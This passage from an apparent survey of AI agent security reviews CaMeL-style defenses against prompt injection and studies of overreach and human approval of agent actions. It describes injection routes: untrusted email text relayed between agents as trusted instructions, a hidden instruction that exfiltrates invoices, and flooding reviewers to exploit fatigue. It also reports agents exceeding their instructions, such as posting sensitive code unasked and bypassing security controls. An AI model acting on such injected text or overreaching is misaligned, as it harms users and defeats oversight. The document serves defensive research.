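The result of zero successful attacks also depends partly on how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This kept the comparison clean, but a company labeling its own data won't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labels too little as untrusted, it will miss attacks, and if it labels too much, the agent will complete fewer tasks than the table shows.

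Papers differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of the CaMeL release and found that it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing system completed 59.

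The set-up may explain part of the gap. CaMeL has to write its program before any tool returns a result, so it needs a description of each tool's output, which AgentDojo doesn't supply. The original evaluation added these descriptions, and so did *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026).

The best recent figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a lead agent divides among four others. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

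Most of the failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step it later needed. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the plan continued without accounting for the change. The system, which was meant to prevent attacks, made these accidental errors harder to notice.

CaMeL also adds less protection to stronger models, at least against standard attacks. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against unprotected GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since attackers who could adapt their methods had some success against every leading model in a large public competition. A user who faces only standard attacks might reasonably decline to give up 13 tasks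 in 100 for this protection, but a bank probably can't assume that its attackers will use only standard methods.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to flow control because they test both protected and unprotected agents working alone, though in practice the makers of unprotected agents usually require a person to approve consequential actions. So the researchers counted the tasks an agent could complete without any approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks. Adding flow checks, so that only actions that failed a check needed approval, raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

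The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It can take the rules into account when planning and can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten separate actions. This means far fewer interruptions, but all ten actions then depend on one decision. If the email contains a hidden instruction, the agent will treat that as trusted too.

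The approach also takes more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports that, compared with an undefended agent, the amount of text the models processed increased 1.88 times for the CaMeL design and 29.6 times for the FIDES design, which sends the full history to the planning model at every step.

### Agents that instruct other agents

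Combining agents that are each secure can also cause harm. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a lead agent gives jobs to specialized agents. In the train example, one agent might read the mail and another send the messages. The lead agent treats the email as untrusted and keeps it out of its planning model's input. But when it tells the messaging agent to send a summary of the email, it includes the summary in the request. The messaging agent treats requests from the lead agent as coming from its user, so its planning model receives the untrusted text as a trusted instruction.

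The researchers confirmed that an attack could succeed in this way even though every agent was running CaMeL. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, in any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, outside text can change the overall plan for at least one request.

This closely resembles what happened when Android apps carried out requests from other apps, and the fix is broadly similar. Peters-Gill and colleagues' *multi-CaMeL* splits each request into an instruction that must not depend on anything a tool has returned and a set of labeled variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The labels stay attached to the data when it moves between agents.

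In the AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average. Multi-CaMeL works only in a strict hierarchy, where each agent takes orders from a single superior. Agents that talk to each other as equals or share memory would need additional protection.

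### Benchmarks of whole sequences

AgentDojo measures whether planted instructions succeed, so it leaves out combinations of actions that go wrong for other reasons. Several benchmarks from 2026 examine the whole sequence of an agent's actions, called a *trajectory*. *AgentHazard* (2026) contains 2,653 cases, each of which pairs a harmful goal with steps that look legitimate one at a time. A reviewer who checks each step separately should approve most of them, so the benchmark is a good test of whether an agent or its safeguards notice where the steps are leading. Its designers chose the cases for this property, so the number of cases doesn't show how common such harm is.

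*ATBench* (2026) tests whether a model reviewing a completed trajectory can judge if the whole of it was safe or unsafe. For unsafe trajectories, the model can also be asked to identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. The trajectories were generated with a model, come in safe and unsafe pairs, and were all checked by people. Because of the pairing, a reviewer can't score well just by calling every trajectory with a certain tool unsafe.

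Some of the risks in ATBench appear early and do damage only much later. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this pattern to two real agent products. In the OpenClaw version, the risk may come from a tool's description or from something the agent saw earlier in the session, and it becomes dangerous only when the agent reaches a sensitive action such as sending data out, deleting files or running code. A permission check on the final action alone would lack the information needed to detect the risk.

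ATBench gives one verdict for the whole trajectory and doesn't mark the step where it became unsafe. A reviewer could therefore do well on it by recognizing a leak after the message is sent. To prevent the leak, a gate has to decide before the message is sent, when it has seen only part of the trajectory. ATBench also doesn't measure how often agents behave unsafely in use, so a reviewer's high score doesn't show how much harm it would prevent.

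## When does context make a permitted action harmful?

Circumstances that the permission category leaves out can also make a single permitted action harmful on its own, even without an attacker. Privacy researchers have a well-developed account of which circumstances matter, at least for actions that involve information.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of *contextual integrity* in 2004. On this theory, people have privacy when information about them flows in ways that fit the setting, even if it isn't kept secret. A patient expects a doctor to pass a test result to a specialist, but not to pass the same result to the patient's employer.

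Five facts describe a flow of information. A permission to read contacts covers some of them:

| Part of the flow | In the medical example | Does "read contacts" record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The doctor | Yes, the user's phone |
| Recipient | The specialist or the employer | Partly: the app, but not the companies it passes the data to |
| Subject | The patient | No. The subjects are the people in the address book, and nobody asks them |
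| Type of information | A test result | Yes |
| Terms of sharing | In confidence, for treatment | No: neither the purpose nor the occasion |

Nissenbaum uses the norms of a setting, such as medicine or friendship, as the standard. Studies of phones mostly use the individual user's expectations instead, because they are easier to measure. Those expectations can conflict with the norms, since a user may willingly share an address book that their friends would rather keep private.

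### Data that apps used out of sight

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how often apps used data in ways that went against users' expectations. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week, with their own SIM cards, accounts and apps moved across. The researchers did not mention privacy in the recruitment notice. Each time an app used a permission, the phone recorded the app, the permission, whether the user could tell that the app was running, and whether the screen was on. It also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as those for location and text messages.

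The phones logged 27 million requests, over 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. The most common invisible request only checked whether the phone had a network connection. But apps also obtained sensitive data, mostly location, 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds, and 77% of those occasions were invisible. Android showed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps mostly worked out the location in other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

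At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used a sensitive permission. In one screenshot, the user was playing Solitaire while the music app Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal the phone's location. After learning what the app had accessed, participants said whether they would have prevented it. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app didn't need the data, and in about a third, they thought the data was too private.

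Participants would have blocked 43% of requests from apps they couldn't see, compared with 29% from apps they could. When the same person judged the same app using the same permission twice, the two answers agreed 51.3% of the time, so a standing rule based on the first answer would have done about as well as a coin toss. Agreement rose to 83.5% when the app's visibility was also the same both times.

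Wijesekera and colleagues also built a statistical model of people's decisions about permission requests made while the screen was on. The app, its visibility and the person deciding helped to explain those decisions, but leaving out the type of permission improved the model. This counts against organizing a system by type of permission, but the result covers only a few sensitive permissions, and type mattered more when the screen was off.

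These answers show what people wanted to block, which may differ from what would have harmed them. Participants tried to pick what an app had accessed from five options before they learned the answer. They were right 24% of the time for the requests they went on to block, barely better than guessing. Some of them had probably also misjudged what the app needed.

### Predicting what users would allow

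If users' decisions depend on context, a phone might learn the pattern and stop asking. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 131 people over an average of 32 days. About once a day, participants saw a prompt describing something an app had just accessed and answered whether they would have allowed it. They wanted to deny 60% of these requests. But the prompts made clear that the answers would have no effect, so participants lost nothing by refusing. In the study by Cao and colleagues, where refusals took effect, people refused 16.7% of requests.

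The researchers then worked out how often various rules would have matched the participants' answers. All the rules below except the first apply the user's first answer to every later request of the same kind:

| Rule | Median accuracy | Accuracy for people whose answers varied | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 25.0% | 44.1% | 0 |
| Ask once for each app and permission | 84.6% | 64.5% | 12.3 |
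| The same, but ask separately when the app is out of sight | 83.3% | 64.3% | 15.8 |

The second rule, which Android adopted in 2015, repeats a user's first answer. It does well overall because 53% of participants allowed or denied nearly everything, so their first answer almost always matched their later ones. For the other 47%, the rule was wrong about a third of the time.

Accounting for visibility added prompts without improving accuracy, even for the people whose decisions depended on it. This is hard to reconcile with the jump from 51.3% to 83.5% in the earlier study. The two studies measure different things, since one pools pairs of answers and the other takes the median across people, but the later study deserves more weight because it used about ten times as many answers.

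A machine-learning model did better. It started from other participants' answers and used the permission, the app's visibility, the time of day and how the user had answered in similar circumstances. After 12 prompts per person, its median accuracy was 96.8%. Much of that accuracy again comes from people who always answered the same way. For everyone else, the model made 43% fewer errors than Android's rule but still got about one decision in five wrong. Wijesekera and colleagues also assumed that developers would not try to fool the model, but a developer who knew that visibility counted in an app's favor could easily make the app visible.

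### What people want agents to share

An agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single request, so asking the user about each one would defeat much of the agent's purpose. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant decided what data to share for 20 requests, choosing between always sharing, sharing this time, refusing this time and never sharing. In five of the requests, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

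Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment tasks and 22.2% in finance tasks. A separate rule for each area would still have been too coarse. Within travel tasks, they chose "always" for 43.9% of the data involving a calendar but 17.8% of the data involving a cloud drive, because the drive held documents such as passport scans.

Participants' decisions also depended on what they thought the task required. They shared unnecessary data 38% of the time when they recognized that it was unnecessary, and 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary. Nearly all of them (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once. A system that learns from these decisions will also learn the mistakes in them.

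The researchers built a predictor that combined a person's earlier decisions about what to share with those of people who had answered similarly. It matched 85.1% of users' decisions, while sharing everything would have matched 69%. It allowed 15.2% of the sharing that users would have refused and blocked 14.8% of the sharing they would have allowed. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, it matched 66.9%, slightly less than sharing everything would have.

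The test was also easier than real use would be. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers, which left out the more than half of all cases where participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The predictor reached 94.4% accuracy when it answered only if very confident, but that covered 25.9% of the decisions and would leave the user to make the rest. It did worst on some of the data that people most need to protect, with 59% accuracy for payment details compared with 100% for hobbies. People also disagreed with one another much more about payment details than about hobbies.

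### The same push to two repositories

Some of the missing context is a plain fact that a gate can look up. Programmers use the command "git push" to upload changes to a shared copy of a project, called a repository. Anthropic points out that the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. For example, pushing a team's private code to a public repository would leak it.

Two git pushes can have the same sender, type of information and command, and differ only in the recipient. A rule that matches the command's text can't distinguish them, since the command may not contain an address, and an address doesn't show who can read the repository. Claude Code's automatic reviewer therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. The result applies only at that moment, since the owner of a private repository could make it public the next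 day.

The same approach works for harms that contextual integrity doesn't cover because they don't involve information reaching the wrong person. The command "git reset --hard" throws away changes that the programmer hasn't committed to the project's history. This can destroy a day's work, but is harmless if everything has been committed. The reviewer now sees any uncommitted changes before it decides.

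### Staying within the request

An agent can't look up what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues built their tests of overreach from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, collected from online forums, news reports, legal documents and research. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which specific actions lay outside it. In one case, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, although the user hadn't asked it to post anything.

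The researchers turned the 44 cases into test tasks and made 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for 286 in total. They left the unauthorized actions possible, so the tests measured what agents do when nothing blocks them. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software, overreached in between 10.5% and 26.6% of runs. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). These rates don't show how often agents overreach in everyday use, because every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overreached.

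Agents overreached more often under everyday pressures than when malicious text was planted in the task. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overreached in 23.5% of runs under pressures such as an outdated instruction or a shortcut that was easier than the proper route, and in 17.6% of runs with malicious text.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software and the kind of task, but it doesn't prove that consulting the user reduced overreach. Another limitation is that the simulated user always answered and had exact preferences.

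What a request covers can be unclear even to people who can read it. In one task, a user asked an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent added the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator considered this an overreach, but the AI model that judged the results did not. The two agreed in 97 of the 100 runs that both assessed.

### Acting too soon and asking too often

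*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) has 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. It counts both overreach and unnecessary asking, because an agent that asked about everything would do very well on a test that counted only overreach. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Under that instruction, moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently is riskier.

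Three computer science students labeled the right response for each scenario, and the majority label served as the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where most of the students wouldn't have, and held back in 19.4% of those where most would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, these rates were 20.2% and 29.0%. The students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little.

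Pochampally compared 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature and measured how much less often the ten models acted. The rate fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user hadn't requested the action, by 17 to 63 points when the action couldn't be undone, and by 0 to 65 points when a mistake would have worse consequences. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect, which is striking given how much weight contextual integrity puts on the recipient. But Pochampally tested each feature in only three basic situations, and a model that reacts to a change doesn't necessarily make the right decision.

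The students were more accepting of unrequested actions than the models were. Even when the user had asked for something narrower, 53% of the students' votes favored going ahead. Zhang and colleagues would count many such actions as overreach, so some of the failures on their benchmark may be actions that users would welcome.

Pochampally also wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words and for phrases suggesting that information was missing. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models reacted as intended in 46% to 71% of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a rule could often agree with the students and still rarely change its decision within a pair. The rule works much like a set of coarse categories, which suggests that such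 categories can also look accurate on average while missing the details that should change the decision.

All ten models also asked less often when they did the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of cases when judging, but stopped to ask the user anything in only 4.2% when it carried out the same tasks with tools. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear, but a model's stated caution is evidently a poor guide to how it will act.

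### What users complain about

For failures outside the laboratory, the largest collection comes from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 accounts of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted these into 23 categories, including:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
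|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Exposed information | 2.5% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked needlessly | 1.2% |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask as about agents that asked needlessly. The problems themselves may not occur in that ratio, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. Most of the communities were for programmers or people who run their own models. In a check against human labels, the language model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures.

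Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had met. The failures' ranking on Reddit was unrelated to their ranking among these users. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information had experienced it. But participants thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so some leaks may be missing from both counts.

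### Could the category include the context?

One solution is to add the missing circumstances to the permission category. Android does this for location by letting users allow access only while the app is in use, and Anthropic's repository check does something similar for code. Both rely on facts that software can easily observe. Covering every circumstance that matters would require considerably more decisions and information.

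A category that takes account of *k* yes-or-no facts splits into 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases, so five facts turn one rule into 32. Even one extra fact can add prompts. In their 2015 study, Wijesekera and colleagues estimated that asking once for each combination of app, permission and visibility would have meant an average of 34 prompts per person in the first week, and as many as 77 for one participant. Asking only when an app would actually obtain data would have reduced the average to 29. Splitting a category also leaves fewer past answers to support each rule, which may be why the extra prompts in the 2017 study did not improve accuracy.

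Judging every flow of personal data also requires collecting personal data, which creates a sizable new flow. While developing their predictor, Wijesekera and colleagues recorded browsing habits, phone calls and whether people took selfies. They proposed sending a summary of such data from each phone to a central server every few prompts. The information a system relies on may also be false. One pressure that Zhang and colleagues tested was a forged policy or approval that made an agent's authority look broader than it was.

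Prediction spares users from answering every question, but it can only extend choices people have already made. A written rule can set a better standard. When Pochampally gave three models cases where a written policy determined the right answer, they were correct at least 97% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. Yang and colleagues tested a related idea by telling coding agents explicitly what they were authorized to do. Naming permission categories after consequences would also set some of the policy in advance. But someone still has to decide beforehand what the rule should be, and a user who asks an agent to clean up a folder may not have thought about whether the thumbnails should be recoverable.

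## Do people catch harmful agent actions when asked to approve them?

When a permission category includes both safe and harmful actions, the usual solution is to ask the user to approve each action. The user knows things the category doesn't capture, such as which folder matters and what "clean up" was supposed to mean. Approval prompts could therefore work much better than a fixed rule, but only if the user can pick out the harmful requests among the harmless ones, even after dozens of prompts.

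### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest direct test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

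The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked only 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Willison pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

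Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Still, the drop is large, and fatigue is the obvious explanation.

Asking users for approval is hard to justify at these catch rates. In the earlier example, where one message in 50 is harmful, a user who catches 13.6% of the harmful messages benefits from being asked only if the burden of each prompt is less than about 1/370 of the harm done by one such message. For a user who catches 5%, the burden must be less than 1/1,000 of that harm.

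The experiment probably understates how well people catch harmful actions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed (correctly) that nothing they approved could do damage. Anthropic, which sells the reviewer, doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless actions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Clearly dangerous commands are also an easy test for the reviewer, which missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions in the runs that Yang and colleagues recorded.

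People catch many more harmful actions when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. People who choose to play a security game may also know more than the average tester. Even so, the gap between their 88% catch rate on obviously destructive commands and the 13.6% in Anthropic's test is so wide that most of Anthropic's testers probably failed because they weren't looking for danger, not because they couldn't have recognized it.

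Some players caught threats by refusing nearly every command. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the share at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

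A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. Suppose a share *p* of requests deserves refusal, and the user has a miss rate *m* and a false-block rate *b*. The user then approves

*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

of all requests. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. So does someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random. Most agent commands are routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so careful users should approve nearly all of them. The experiment is much better evidence of carelessness, because every substituted command deserved refusal and the testers still approved 86%.

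However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People who approved everything by reflex would approve plans too, so the difference may come partly from what users have to judge. A plan describes what the agent intends to do to the project, so users can compare it with what they wanted. To judge a command, they have to work out its consequences themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found a similar contrast in the products it reviewed. Plans and previews of file changes gave users the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gave the least.

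But rejecting a plan doesn't show that a user caught something harmful, because they may just prefer another design or want one step changed. A command to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with. A plan may also leave out the command that later causes harm.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on plans. In the study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Plan-based strategies reduced the number of problematic actions agents took, but didn't improve people's success in stopping them nearly as much once they were visible. Approving a plan seems to help mainly by steering the agent away from problematic actions, so users still need another protection against problems the plan doesn't cover.

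### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Programmers are used to checking other people's work, so we might expect them to review agents' actions well. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed the agents' code, and how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review.

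Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference well within chance. When reviewing code, developers can see changes that have already been made. An approval prompt interrupts other work and requires them to predict what an action will do, often including effects that will never appear in the code, such as a leaked password.

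The figures for individual actions are less alarming than the 61%. Across the whole sample, the share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Some of those approvals were surely reasonable, since a familiar, low-risk request may not need a close look. The developers also reported their own habits, and the survey didn't ask about standing rules that approve commands in advance.

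Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check actions less before approving them.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This may only mean that careful people inspect diffs, but it could also be that people review better when they have something concrete to look at.

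The developers' reasons for intervening resemble the pattern with plans. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

### What practitioners weigh and what they can't see

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their permission decisions and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

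Practitioners say they consider much more than the category when deciding whether to approve a request. They pay closer attention if the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%), or if the request is unexpected (63.6%). They are more willing to agree when the agent works in an isolated environment (82.2%) or has clearly limited access (81.3%), and less willing when the request doesn't fit the task (67.3%). Interviewees also asked whether they could undo the action. One preferred to make justified deletions personally and relied on backups to recover from mistakes.

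These considerations are mostly sensible, and several concern context that a label like "run shell commands" leaves out. Respondents' preference for read-only access, which 98.1% were more willing to grant, is less well founded because prompt injection starts with something the agent reads. Still, 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data.

Approval prompts often lack the facts that practitioners want to consider. Interviewees could judge what they saw, such as outputs and file changes, but were much less sure how the agent used their data or what its subagents were doing in the background. In the survey, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents took the actions they claimed. One interviewee approved a request, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

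The same interviewee once refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A refusal may mean "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all", and a deny button doesn't distinguish the two.

An approval is just as ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve the same request repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry. A system that learns from those approvals, or a "don't ask again" button that makes one a standing rule, would then record fatigue or haste as a preference. Salerno and colleagues also cite *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which describes a simulation with 113 people in which a human explicitly approved most of the overreaches.

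### Do agent prompts fail for the same reasons as phone permissions?

Phone permissions failed because users didn't look, didn't understand the wording, or lacked a fact the screen didn't show. All three problems also occur with agents, but in different proportions.

Inattention looks like a bigger problem for agent prompts than for the prompts phone users see while using an app. Phone users refused 16.7% of requests in the study by Cao and colleagues, while Claude Code's users refuse 3%. The number of prompts probably explains much of the difference. The phone users made about 21 decisions each in 30 days, while Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of decisions from its prompts every day. In that respect, agent prompts are closer to Android's old installation warnings, which few users looked at.

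Misunderstanding is probably less common among programmers, at least for simple commands. Many phone users didn't know what "phone state and identity" meant, but most developers can recognize a command that deletes a disk. Long commands that combine several operations are harder to understand, and many people who use agents now don't program.

Missing information is as serious a problem in agent prompts as it was in phone permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. One prompt was for running "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but the script could contain any code. The user could read the whole prompt and still not know what the command would do, as was true of several phone permissions.

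People who pay attention can also miss problems if they don't know what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 cases, the code had a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks. Participants did some further checking in 65 of those cases but fixed the fault in only 28.

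Reviewers often checked the wrong thing. In 23 cases they used a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, their test exposed the fault but they didn't recognize it. They still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. They were reviewing finished code that they could run and test, whereas someone approving a command has to judge it before it runs.

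### Prompts that help

If people miss harmful actions partly because the approval prompt leaves out information, adding that information should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with compositional harm in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

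Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests, using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
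| The same facts, organized around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The sum of the two error rates fell from 63% to 38%, so the fuller prompts helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones and didn't just make them refuse more. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that it made no difference to harmful approvals. Organizing them this way didn't help when the harm depended on several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two prompts.

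Half of the requests were harmful, so these volunteers had good reason to stay alert. The benefit could be smaller for someone who sees a harmful request once a month. The system that tracked the files' origins also missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test, and a user who trusts its summary may approve the ones it misses.

Developers can also design prompts to regain the user's attention. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem when the screen showed a fixed notice about risks, compared with 20% with persistent reminders and 25% with alerts that interrupted the work.

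The alerts worked best where people could easily check the agent's output. The share who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% to 50% in a search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Some of those who missed it trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

Better displays can create the same false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

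More informative prompts also take longer to review. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest version. Few people would keep that up, so informative prompts are practical only if people are asked for approval much less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many actions to a reviewer who gets tired can make an agent less safe, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

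## Do categories named after consequences work better?

Most permission categories name a technical operation, such as "run shell commands". They could instead name effects that people recognize, such as spending money, sending a message, deleting something or reading private data. Someone who doesn't know what a tool called "execute_query" does may still know whether an agent should delete their records. One rule about deletion could also cover tools from many companies and replace many approval prompts.

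Categories named after consequences work only if software can predict what consequences a tool call will have. The categories also have to separate the actions users want from the ones they don't. A system could recognize every payment and still let an agent buy something nobody asked for.

### Labels written by the tool's developer

MCP already has a small vocabulary of consequences. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, to each tool it offers:

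| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing | What agent software might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the approval prompt |
| Destructive | If it makes changes, might it do more than add things? | Yes | Show a warning |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it deal with anything outside its own system? | Yes | Distrust what comes back |

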